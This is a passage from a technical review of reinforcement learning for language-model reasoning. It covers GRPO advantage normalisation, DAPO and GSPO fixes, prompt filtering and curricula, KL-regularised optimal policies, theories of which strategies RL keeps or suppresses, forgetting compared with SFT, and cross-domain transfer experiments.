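where $|o_i|$ is the length of answer $i$ in tokens, $\rho_{i,t}$ is PPO's ratio for its token $t$, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence from the reference model. DeepSeekMath drew 64 answers per question, set $\beta$ to 0.04 and made only one update per batch. With a single update the ratio is still exactly 1, so the clipping has no effect. It matters when developers reuse a batch.

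Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and two attempts are correct. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}\approx0.433$. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of $(1-0.25)/0.433\approx+1.73$, and each wrong one gets $(0-0.25)/0.433\approx-0.58$. The two positive advantages add up to 3.46 and the six negative ones to −3.46. The table shows how these values change with the number of correct answers.

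| Correct out of 8 | Advantage of each correct rollout | Advantage of each wrong rollout | Total size of all advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 5.29 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 6.93 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 8.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 5.29 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

When all eight rollouts fail or all eight succeed, each reward equals the mean (0 for failure, 1 for success) and the standard deviation is zero. The software then sets every advantage to zero, so the rewards have no effect on the weights, though the KL penalty can still change them. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training on 190 problems that a small model had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts. The advantages vanished, and the updates mostly held the model near its starting point.

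A lone success gets the largest weight, which helps a rare skill grow quickly. But *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) warns that a lone lucky guess gets the same weight. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. If a judge model scores two answers 0.62 and the other six 0.60, the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58, as if two answers had been right and six wrong.

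### What DAPO and GSPO fix

*DAPO* (2025) makes several fixes to GRPO. The main one, dynamic sampling, discards groups in which all the answers are right or all are wrong, and samples more prompts until the batch is full. DAPO also sets separate clipping limits for increases and decreases in a token's probability. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the standard values as 0.28 upwards and 0.2 downwards. A token with a probability of 0.01 can then rise to 0.0128 in one round instead of 0.012, so unusual steps can become more likely slightly faster. The same paper notes that DAPO drops the KL penalty.

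GRPO averages within each answer first, so a token in a 1,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 100-token answer. DAPO corrects this by averaging over all the tokens in the group together, so long answers count for more. DAPO also reduces the reward for answers that run too long (*Learning from Hard Prompts*, 2026).

GSPO deals with instability in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their sub-networks ("experts") for each token. According to *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), about 10% of the experts active for a given answer changed after each update of a 48-layer Qwen model. A token's ratio can then jump because different experts processed it. GSPO uses one ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of the token ratios. If one token in a 100-token answer doubles in probability and the others stay the same, that token's ratio is 2 but the answer's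 ratio is only $2^{1/100}\approx1.007$.

GSPO uses this ratio both to weight the updates and to decide which answers to clip. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed the weighting, kept the clipping and got almost the same learning curves, so the benefit probably comes from clipping whole answers.

### Why the choice of prompts is part of the feedback

With right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO learns only from prompts that the model sometimes solves. PPO has nearly the same limit, because a good value model predicts 0 for a problem that the model never solves and 1 for one that it always solves, which leaves no surprise to learn from. If the model solves a prompt with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ rollouts gives no signal is

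$$p^G+(1-p)^G.$$

For eight rollouts this is under 1% at $p=0.5$ and 10% at $p=0.25$, but 92% at $p=0.01$.

Such prompts are common. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, gave the small model Qwen3-1.7B eight attempts at each of 37,970 competition-style mathematics problems. It never solved 34.3% of them and always solved 17.1%, so about half the problems gave no signal. On a set of Python tasks, 68% gave no signal. If a developer trained this model on equal numbers of prompts from the two sets, about three mathematics prompts would affect it at first for every two programming prompts that did. *EP-GRPO* (2026) cites earlier work that found drastic differences of this kind between tasks when a model trains on a mixture of them.

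The feedback focus therefore depends on the model's current abilities as well as on the developer's list of tasks. A skill gets no training if the model always fails or always succeeds at it, however many prompts require it. Training on other prompts can still weaken a mastered skill by changing the weights it relies on, and the reward does nothing to prevent this. If the skill slips, some rollouts start to fail and the signal returns, provided that prompts requiring the skill are still in the training data.

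Partial credit makes groups with no signal less common. Koyluoglu also trained a financial research agent whose reward was the share of rubric criteria each report met. Only 1.1% of its groups had no signal, because two long reports almost never get exactly the same mark.

### Filtering prompts by success rate

Developers can measure success rates once, before training, and remove prompts that are too easy or too hard. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose 5,000 mathematics problems for a 4-billion-parameter model this way, using difficulty labels from a different model. But such labels go out of date as the model being trained improves. Filtering during training, as DAPO does, keeps up with these improvements but wastes the rollouts it discards.

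Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, tested how strict such a filter should be. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with 16 rollouts per problem and averaged its scores on five mathematics benchmarks. Plain GRPO reached 26.3%. Discarding only the prompts with no signal gave 27.3%, and keeping only prompts with success rates between 0.3 and 0.7 gave 30.1%. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the strict filter raised the average from 39.6% to 41.8%.

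Filters that removed only hard prompts or only easy ones did worse than no filter, with scores of 23.8% to 25.9%. Bae and colleagues attribute this to the need to balance rewarded and penalised answers. But two of these filters removed only prompts with no signal. Removing those should do little harm, so part of the variation is probably noise.

Koyluoglu's comparison controls more carefully for noise and compute, with two runs per method and a learning rate tuned separately for each method. It includes a curriculum that predicts which prompts will be useful before the model attempts them. The software first sorts the prompts into nine bins by how many of eight attempts the untrained model got right. During training it keeps estimating how much the rewards vary within each bin, draws mostly from the bins with the most variation, and occasionally retries the others in case the model has changed.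 The table gives accuracy on 500 held-out problems after 250 steps.

| Method | Accuracy | Training groups with no signal | Rollouts generated per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 37.5% | – | – |
| Random prompts | 40.2% | 46% | 64 |
| Filter once before training | 41.2% | 18% | 64 |
| Curriculum | 42.3% | 11% | 64 |
| DAPO | 42.5% | 0% | 137 |

DAPO and the curriculum did equally well, but DAPO generated more than twice as many rollouts. That comparison used one of the curriculum's best settings. Across ten ways of dividing rollouts between prompts, the curriculum beat random prompts by an average of 0.64 points, and the share of no-signal groups it removed didn't predict the size of its lead. Sorting the prompts also took about 304,000 rollouts, 19 times as many as one of these training runs used, although many runs can reuse the result.

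The curriculum, which concentrated on problems of medium difficulty, made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. Averaged over the ten settings, it raised the share of problems solved in all 16 attempts to 15.1%, against 14.2% with random prompts, but the share solved at least once was about the same.

### Making hard tasks learnable

Filtering can't help with a skill if the model never succeeds at it. The usual remedy is to run SFT first, so that the model succeeds often enough for RL to work. Bae and colleagues, for instance, first trained their 3-billion-parameter model on 1,100 worked solutions. In Qu's string puzzles, 100 worked examples were enough for RL to begin.

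These examples may matter more for the method they demonstrate than for their details. In *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, Pang, Cao and Luo (2025) trained a model to decide whether two numbers in a company's financial documents refer to the same fact, using SFT on explanations written by people and then RL on answers alone. Using a tenth as many explanations, or corrupting a quarter of them, made little difference to the final result as long as the explanations followed the same procedure. They limit this claim to tasks that a single fixed procedure can solve, which excludes most competition mathematics.

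Developers can also make the task easier at first. A curriculum starts with simpler problems and moves to harder ones as the model improves. The method in *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) instead gives the model the beginning of a reference solution and lets it finish. The model succeeds more often when it receives more of the solution, so developers can adjust the difficulty by changing the length of this prefix. With this method, a substantial fraction of previously unsolved training problems gave a signal.

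### How an RL update differs from an SFT update

*DeepSeekMath* describes SFT and RL with one formula that gives each token's gradient a weight. In SFT, the tokens come from example answers, and each has a weight of 1. In GRPO, the tokens come from the model's own answers, and the weight depends on the reward and can be negative.

Suppose a model always calculates 17 × 24 as 17 × 20 + 17 × 4, but a worked example uses 17 × 25 − 17. SFT on this example makes every token of the new method more likely, with the strongest effect on tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability. RL can reinforce the new method only if the model tries it. SFT can therefore introduce behaviour that the model would almost never produce, but it also trains the model to copy wording and habits that don't help it get the answer right.

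SFT also gives far more information per answer than RL. A 300-token solution supplies 300 targets, one for each position, while a right-or-wrong reward supplies at most one bit of information for the whole answer. Because all 300 tokens share that reward, RL can isolate the tokens that mattered only by comparing many rollouts. If an opening phrase appears equally often in correct and incorrect answers, the updates that raise and lower its probability roughly cancel, while a step that is more common in correct answers becomes more probable over time.

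DeepSeekMath tested these differences separately on a 1.3-billion-parameter model and two mathematics benchmarks. One method sampled answers from the SFT model, kept the correct ones and trained on them with equal weight. Sampling from the current model instead made little difference early on but was clearly better later, when the current model had become less like the SFT model. GRPO, which also penalised bad answers and scaled the weights by the reward, did better still, and scoring each step improved it further. In on-policy distillation, the model writes its own answers, as in RL, and a teacher model supplies a target for every token, as in SFT.

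## What theory predicts about which skills are kept and which are suppressed

The policy gradient describes a single small step, but theorists also want to know where thousands of steps lead and which of the model's earlier skills survive. There is an exact formula for the outcome on one training prompt with a KL penalty. Predicting what happens on other prompts takes much stronger assumptions.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

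Call the model before RL $\pi_0$, and consider one prompt with possible answers $y$ and rewards $R(y)$. Training with a KL penalty aims for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence from the old model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution in a few lines. Because the probabilities have to add up to 1, the derivation includes a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, a standard way to enforce such a constraint. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each probability is zero:

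$$R(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0.$$

Solving for $\log\pi(y)$ gives $\log\pi_0(y)+R(y)/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Taking exponentials then gives

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the sum of the numerators over all answers. The new probability of an answer is therefore proportional to its old probability times exp(reward / $\beta$). *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that no other policy does as well. The objective equals $\beta\log Z$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, and that divergence is zero only when the two are identical. The formula is older than language models. Physicists call it the Boltzmann distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces its use with KL costs to work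 in control theory from 2005 and 2007.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.2, correct answers get a reward of 1 and all others get 0. The probability of each correct answer is then multiplied by $e^5\approx148$ before normalisation. If the only correct answer had a probability of 1%, its new probability is $1.48/(1.48+0.99)$, or about 60%. An answer that had a probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its reward. Because all correct answers get the same reward, their relative probabilities still come from the model's earlier training. If two correct answers started at 2% and 1%, the first is still twice as likely afterwards.

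When $\beta$ is reduced to 0.05, the factor is about 485 million, so a correct answer that started with a probability of one in a million would end at 99.8%. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the best policy approaches the old distribution restricted to correct answers. The formula describes only the best policy, though, and training may never reach it if the correct answer doesn't appear in any rollout.

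### Choosing a strategy, then carrying it out

This formula applies to the prompts in the training set. To predict the effect on other prompts, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, analyse a simplified model that answers in two stages. It first picks a strategy $z$ from a fixed list and then uses it to write an answer $y$:

$$\pi(z,y\mid x)=\pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,z).$$

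Calculating 17 × 24 as 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 and calculating it as 17 × 25 − 17 would be two different strategies. A strategy is valid for a prompt if it is a sound way to solve the problem in that prompt.

Each prompt $x$ has a fixed list of numbers, its features $\phi(x)$, and the model scores each strategy by a weighted sum of them. All prompts share the weights, so training on one prompt changes the choice of strategy on another. The size of this effect depends on the overlap between the new prompt $x'$ and the training prompt $x_i$:

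$$c(x',x_i)=\frac{\langle\phi(x'),\phi(x_i)\rangle}{\lVert\phi(x_i)\rVert^2}.$$

With an overlap of 1, a change in a strategy's score carries over in full, and with an overlap of 0 it has no effect. A strategy's support on the new prompt is the sum of the overlaps with all training prompts for which it is valid. Let $\mathcal S(x')$ be the set of strategies with the most support, and $\mathcal M(x')$ the set of strategies that are valid for the new prompt. Theorem 4.1 gives the probability that the trained model picks a valid strategy, in the limit where the KL penalty shrinks towards zero:

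$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(\mathcal M(x')\mid x')=\frac{\pi_0(\mathcal S(x')\cap\mathcal M(x')\mid x')}{\pi_0(\mathcal S(x')\mid x')}.$$

Training eliminates every strategy outside the best-supported set and redistributes their probability among the remaining strategies, in proportion to the probability each had before. Whether a strategy works on the new prompt does not affect whether training keeps it.

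Suppose a model facing a new task uses strategies A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and training supports A and B equally but not C. A and B had a combined probability of 0.8, so A rises to $0.5/0.8=0.625$, B rises to 0.375 and C falls to 0. If the model carries out each strategy perfectly, its success depends on which strategies work on the new task.

| Works on the new task | Success before | Success after | Pass@16 before | Pass@16 after |
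|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 0.50 | 0.625 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Only B | 0.30 | 0.375 | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Only C | 0.20 | 0 | 97.2% | 0% |
| A and C | 0.70 | 0.625 | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The same training causes transfer in the first two rows and forgetting in the last two. When only C works, sixteen attempts almost always included a success before training, but none succeeds afterwards because the model no longer uses C, even though it could still carry it out.

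The limit exaggerates these effects because even a tiny lead in support becomes decisive. Cheng and colleagues also give the result for a fixed $\beta$, which multiplies each strategy's old probability by roughly exp(support / $\beta$). If $\beta$ is 0.2 and A and B have a support of 0.5, they gain a factor of about 12, C falls to 0.02 instead of 0, and pass@16 on the C-only task falls to 28%. If A and B had a support of 0.01, C would fall only to 0.19. The theorem therefore predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

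Cheng and colleagues analyse SFT in the same model. Their Theorem 4.3 has nearly the same form, but under SFT a strategy gains support only from training prompts whose example answer *demonstrates* it. If A and B both solve the training problems and the teacher always uses A, SFT eliminates B. Success on the B-only task then falls from 0.30 to 0, whereas RL raised it to 0.375. If the teacher instead always used C on problems that all three strategies solve, success on the C-only task would rise from 0.20 to 1. SFT is therefore riskier than RL in this model, but not always worse. The comparison slightly favours RL because it includes a KL penalty to preserve the old proportions and the SFT in the analysis does not.

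The theory also accounts for changes in coverage. Pass@k at large $k$ depends mostly on problems the model solves about once in $k$ attempts. Suppose training eliminates every valid strategy for 20% of a benchmark's problems, and the old model's success rate was below 0.3% on at most 5% of the benchmark's problems. By Theorem 5.1, pass@1024 then falls by more than 10 points. Pass@k can also rise without the model gaining a new strategy, if training amplifies rare valid strategies on enough problems.

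### What happened to Qwen and Gemma

Cheng and colleagues trained two real models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. They used GRPO for 200 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 answers to each problem. For comparison, they applied SFT to both models, using 40,000 mathematics solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B. The table shows scores in per cent on seven of their 18 benchmarks.

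| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen RL | Qwen SFT | Gemma before | Gemma RL | Gemma SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 63.0 | 25.9 | 28.4 | 31.4 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 11.9 | 24.4 | 21.0 | 6.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 56.1 | 38.1 | 35.9 | 32.8 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 65.0 | 49.6 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 66.7 | 76.5 | 68.1 | 67.4 |
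| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 4.1 | 43.3 | 52.6 | 9.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 22.0 | 69.3 | 68.1 | 23.9 |

After RL, the two models moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, although a few of the changes were tiny. The theory allows for this, since the models may have started with different preferences and different overlaps between prompts. A simpler explanation is that Qwen had more to gain from learning to give a usable answer, because Gemma had already been through instruction training and Qwen had not. Qwen's score on CoQA, a reading-comprehension test, rose from 11.8 to 53.6 after training on mathematics alone, and better reading probably explains little of that gain.

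SFT lowered Gemma's score on all 14 of these benchmarks and Qwen's on ten. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Qwen lost less because its teacher came from the same family and used strategies that Qwen already tended to use. Both SFT models scored 0 on two tests, which looks more like a failure to answer in the required form than a loss of knowledge. SFT also improved Qwen's mathematics much more than RL did, so the comparison isn't between equal gains on the trained task.

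One of the failures doesn't fit the idea of a lost strategy, because the RL model chose a suitable method but failed to stop. A ToolUse prompt asked for facts about axolotls, and the original Qwen model made one correct call to the tool. The RL model made the same call, but then invented the rest of the exchange and repeated the call, so the grader marked its response wrong.

To look for changes in strategy directly, the team collected 16 answers from Qwen before RL and 16 after it on each of 240 questions. A language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, described the strategy in each answer and grouped answers that used the same one. The answers had no labels showing which model had written them. A second language model checked the results. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.38 to 0.78 for the decrease. On one programming question, eight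 of the answers from before RL used binary search, six used nested loops and two sorted the positions by value. After RL, all 16 used binary search.

In 487 of its 3,840 answers (12.7%), the trained model also used strategies that were missing from the original model's samples. On another programming question, all 16 of the original model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used binary search. This doesn't show that RL created the strategy, because 16 samples can easily miss a rare one. A strategy with a 5% chance of appearing in each answer is absent from 16 samples 44% of the time, so a second set of answers from the original model would also contain some unseen strategies.

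On BoxNet, a set of planning puzzles about moving coloured boxes, RL on mathematics raised Qwen's pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Gemma's pass@1 on the same puzzles fell from 9.1% to 7.3%, but its pass@1024 rose from 16% to 30%. Gemma solved more of the puzzles at least once but became less reliable, on average, on those it had solved before. One puzzle went from no successes in 1,024 attempts to 749.

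On AIME 2024, Qwen's pass@1 doubled while its pass@1024 fell from 90% to 83%. That fall is weak evidence of a lost skill. It comes from two of the 30 problems, one of which the original model had solved three times in 1,024 attempts and the other only once. If a model's true success rate on a problem is 1 in 1,024, it has a 37% chance of failing all 1,024 new attempts, even if it hasn't changed.

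A programming problem provides much better evidence of suppression. The task is to sum the differences between all pairs in a long list, which a program can do quickly by sorting the list first. The original Qwen model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts. A version trained on the mathematics problems plus 5,000 programming problems never solved it in 1,024 attempts, because every program it wrote was too slow. Yet this training raised the model's average success on CodeContests from 19.7% to 31.6%. This is an example of the C-only case within a domain that the training was meant to improve.

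Cheng and colleagues also used their model to explain how scores grow with training compute $C$. If valid strategies gain probability as the theory describes, the score should follow a straight line or an S-shaped curve in $\log C$ over a limited range. They fitted both curves to the first 200 steps and continued training to step 350. Mathematics scores stayed close to the predictions, while programming and planning scores were more erratic. The S-curve did better for the run that included programming, and the straight line for the run on mathematics alone, so the theory doesn't determine when progress will level off.

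### RL's Razor

Nobody can list the strategies of a real model or the ones that each benchmark requires, so Theorem 4.1 is easier to use as an explanation than as a forecast. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, proposed a predictor of forgetting that developers can measure. It is the KL divergence between the original and trained models on prompts $x$ from the new task $\tau$,

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim\tau}\left[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)\right],$$

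and it requires no data from the old tasks. They claim that RL forgets less than SFT because, of the many policies that solve the new task, RL tends to find one close to the original model.

RL reweights the model's own answers, while SFT can introduce answers the model was very unlikely to give. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 25% of the time. Restricting its original distribution $\pi_0$ to correct answers gives a policy $\pi$ with a divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0)$ of $\ln 4\approx1.39$, the lowest possible for a policy that is always correct. If SFT instead teaches the model to always give one particular correct answer that originally had a probability of 1%, the model is also always correct, but the divergence is $\ln 100\approx4.61$.

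Shenfeld and colleagues first tested the claim on a small network trained on images of digits and clothes. They trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothes. The digit task was to name any digit of the right parity, so every even digit was a correct answer for an image of a 4. RL rewarded all correct answers equally, while one version of SFT labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Across about 500 trained networks per method, all the results lay on a single curve relating forgetting to the KL divergence, which explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how much the weights had changed explained only 34% to 58%.

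SFT on the set of correct labels calculated to be closest to the network's original answers caused even less forgetting than RL. This is strong evidence that, at least in the toy task, forgetting depends on the policy that training produces rather than on the algorithm.

In the language-model experiments, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, without a KL penalty, and tested on six unrelated benchmarks. RL left the benchmark scores nearly unchanged, while SFT lowered them as performance on the new task improved. The KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. On the chemistry task, a method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO, and a method that learned from right and wrong answers written by other models behaved like SFT. Sampling from the current model therefore seems to matter more than penalising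 mistakes.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) agree that training on a model's own samples reduces forgetting, but doubt that KL divergence reliably predicts how much it forgets. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on each of three tasks, its average score on other tasks fell by 28 to 39 points after SFT and by at most 3.4 points after GRPO. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. Across two smaller models, several methods and three tasks, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. In two SFT runs on the same task with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the run with a divergence of 39 lost 34.6 points, while the run with a divergence of 48 lost 28.9. This reversal is stronger evidence against the link than the correlation, which pools all three tasks even though divergences on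 one of them ran into the hundreds.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL Forgets!* that earlier tests understated forgetting by using old or narrow tasks. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that handles images and text, on five recent tasks in sequence, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. With GSPO, an RL method, accuracy averaged 70.1% when they tested each task right after its own training, but 55.9% when they tested all five at the end, a substantial loss of 14 points. With SFT, it fell further, from 62.8% to 40.3%.

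Luo and colleagues argue that the divergence that matters is the one on the *old* tasks, and they prove a bound. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and answers are at most $H$ tokens long, the loss on an old task is at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D_{\text{old}}},$$

where $\bar D_{\text{old}}$ is the average KL divergence per token on that task. The divergence on the new task is a good substitute only when the two tasks are similar. The bound is loose, however. With answers of 1,000 tokens and a divergence of just 0.0001 per token, it still allows a loss of 22 points. It guarantees that a model that hardly changes on an old task will keep its score there, but it doesn't show that a model that changes a lot will lose the skill.

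### Where the assumptions fail

Cheng and colleagues assume that the features of any two training prompts are orthogonal (their overlap is zero), though they note that linear independence would be enough. Training can then set the choice of strategy on each training prompt without affecting the others. But vectors can be linearly independent only if they don't outnumber their dimensions. The experiments used 48,000 problems, while the internal vectors of models this size have only thousands of dimensions. The assumption therefore leaves out interference between training problems, such as when two look similar but need different strategies.

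That kind of forgetting does occur. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) saved the above-average answers from GRPO runs and used them for SFT on the starting model, once in their original order and once shuffled. The data were identical, so only the order could cause a difference. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on programming, final success was on average 12.4 points below each problem's earlier peak with the original order, and 4.3 points below it with the shuffled order. Pass@64 was 71.2% with the original order and 77.6% with the shuffled order, and the original order gave lower coverage in five of six settings. As the model improves, different problems provide the training signal, and later updates can overwrite what it learned earlier. A formula that predicts the final policy only from which strategies are valid can't account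 for this.

The theory also assumes that training leaves the features unchanged, whereas real training usually changes the whole network. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how the original and trained models represented Wikipedia paragraphs, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern of similarities. RL models scored 0.94 and SFT models 0.56. Frozen features may therefore be a fair approximation for a short RL run but a poor one for SFT, which weakens Theorem 4.3 more than Theorem 4.1. To predict success on new tasks, the theory must also assume that training doesn't affect how well the model carries out each strategy on those tasks. This excludes an obvious route to transfer, where practising mathematics also makes a model's arithmetic more accurate in physics.

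The theory assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it can't settle whether RL creates new ones. It also assumes that every strategy on the list starts with a nonzero probability and that training follows the exact average update, whereas real training relies on samples. Cheng and colleagues' runs drew about 1.6 million answers in 200 steps, so a strategy with a probability of one in a million would have appeared once or twice, if at all, and would in practice have been missing from the list. The theory also gives no credit for correct answers reached by invalid strategies, although a checker that tests only the final answer rewards them.

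The KL penalty may matter most. Theorem 4.1 describes a tiny penalty, while methods such as DAPO have none. Cheng and colleagues note that without a penalty their model collapses onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. If A and B both solve a training problem, the more common one appears in more rollouts and gains probability faster, until it replaces the other. In the three-strategy example, B would then disappear, and success on the B-only task would fall from 0.30 to 0 instead of rising to 0.375.

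In contrast, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL without a penalty converges to the correct policy closest to the original model, which would preserve B. But the proof requires each update to fit the reweighted answers almost exactly, and it holds for a class of policies that neural networks don't generally belong to. Ordinary gradient steps are much smaller than this requires, so the collapse is the more realistic prediction for a long run without a penalty, although real runs usually stop well before it is complete.

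*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why a small KL penalty may not prevent collapse if the network can't represent the ideal policy exactly. Suppose the best varied policy that the network can represent is correct 98% of the time with a KL divergence of 1, while a policy that always gives the same answer is correct 100% of the time with a divergence of 5. Each policy's score is its accuracy minus $\beta$ times its divergence. At $\beta=0.2$, the varied policy scores 0.78 and the repetitive one scores 0. At $\beta=0.001$, they score 0.979 and 0.995, so training favours the repetitive policy.

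## Experiments that train on one domain and test on others

Theory links transfer to the overlap between training prompts and new ones, but nobody can calculate that overlap for a real model. Experimenters can still measure its effects by training several copies of one model, each on problems from a single domain, and testing every copy on all the domains. If the algorithm and the number of problems stay the same, any differences between the copies that are too large to be due to chance come from the choice of training tasks.

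### Four domains and one small model

Yang and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter base model. They trained each copy on 5,000 problems using GRPO, with eight answers per problem and no KL penalty. The mathematics set contained challenging problems with checkable answers, and the science set contained multiple-choice questions. The logic set consisted of knights-and-knaves problems, in which the solver has to work out which characters always tell the truth and which always lie. The puzzle set mixed 36 other kinds of problem.

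The tests were MATH500 (500 competition problems), GPQA (hard science questions with four options) and unseen problems from the logic and puzzle collections. The table shows percentage accuracy at the first and last training steps, taken from the training curves.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40.6 → 66.3 | 10.7 → 19.6 | 21.3 → 30.3 | 2.1 → 5.9 |
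| Science | 41.8 → 62.6 | 9.6 → 36.9 | 22.3 → 25.9 | 1.5 → 3.9 |
| Logic | 36.4 → 60.6 | 8.1 → 21.5 | 21.1 → 97.7 | 2.8 → 6.2 |
| Puzzles | 40.2 → 58.4 | 10.7 → 29.2 | 20.1 → 32.9 | 2.3 → 29.0 |

Mathematics scores rose by 18 to 26 points whatever the model was trained on. Knights-and-knaves problems, which need no arithmetic, helped almost as much as mathematics problems. But logic scores reached 97.7% after logic training and only 26% to 33% after any other kind, and puzzle scores also improved little without puzzle training. Transfer also depended on direction, since training on logic added 24 points in mathematics while training on mathematics added only 9 in logic.

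All four copies started from the same weights, yet their first scores on MATH500 range from 36.4% to 41.8%. Small differences in the table, such as gains of 24.2 versus 25.7 points, therefore mean little. The gap in the logic domain is far too large to be this kind of noise.

Yang and colleagues also ran a separate final evaluation, which gave different scores. In that evaluation, the mathematics specialist scored 82.8% on MATH500, compared with 66.3% on its training curve, and the logic specialist scored 88.1% in logic, compared with 97.7% on its training curve. The researchers do not explain the differences, so it is only safe to compare scores from the same source.

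### Better reasoning or better-formed answers

Some of these gains may come from learning to give an answer in a form the checker can read. Random guessing on GPQA scores 25%, but the untrained model scored about 10%, so it must often have failed to state a usable choice. Training on mathematics or logic raised its score to around 20%, still below guessing, and it could have improved that much without learning any science. Only the science specialist scored clearly above 25%.

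The same doubt applies to competition mathematics, even though guessing doesn't work there. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested the base model from Yang's experiment before any RL and got 71.6% on MATH500 and 43.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a selection of GPQA questions. Because the weights were identical, the differences of about 30 points between the two experiments must come mostly from the prompts, the sampling or the way the software read the answers.

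When Yin and colleagues trained this model on 5,000 mathematics problems with PPO, its MATH500 score rose by 8.2 points to 79.8%, compared with a gain of 25.7 points on Yang's curve. They found that the share of problems on which the model reasoned correctly but misformatted its answer fell from 1.8% to 0.6%, while the share with reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 19.6%, so most of the 8.2 points came from better reasoning. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different problems and algorithms, but it suggests that perhaps a third of the gain on Yang's curve came from better mathematics and much of the rest from better presentation.

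Reasoning also improved without training on mathematics problems. Yin and colleagues trained another copy on 5,000 ordinary chat prompts, using a preference reward model that was never given a correct answer, and it reached 79.2% on MATH500. The copy trained on mathematics did slightly better only on the hardest problems, scoring 14.3% against 11.7% on recent AIME exams.

Conversation was much harder to improve by training on other domains. On AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge model prefers a model's open-ended answers to a rival's, the base model scored 4.3%, rising to 29.9% after mathematics training and 61.2% after chat training. Scoring answers to the mathematics problems with the preference model instead of a checker raised the 29.9% only to 34.3%, so the choice of prompts mattered as well as the choice of reward. Almost any feedback brings out this model's ability in school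 and competition mathematics, but it needs feedback on conversation to converse well.

### The order of training

Developers often train a model on several domains in turn, and Yang and colleagues also tested this. In their final evaluation, a model trained only on science scored 38.3% on GPQA, a science benchmark. After further training on mathematics, its score fell to 25.4%, about the level of guessing. A model trained on mathematics first and then science scored 40.8% in science and 83.3% in mathematics, slightly better in each than a model trained on that subject alone.

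They also tried all six orders of three domains, and compared them with training on a mixture.

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each domain alone | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 |
| Logic, mathematics, science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| Logic, science, mathematics | 77.0 | 29.3 | 81.7 |
| Mathematics, logic, science | 82.6 | 35.9 | 83.0 |
| Mathematics, science, logic | 82.8 | 38.0 | 75.9 |
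| Science, logic, mathematics | 78.0 | 30.4 | 76.2 |
| Science, mathematics, logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 |
| All three mixed | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 |

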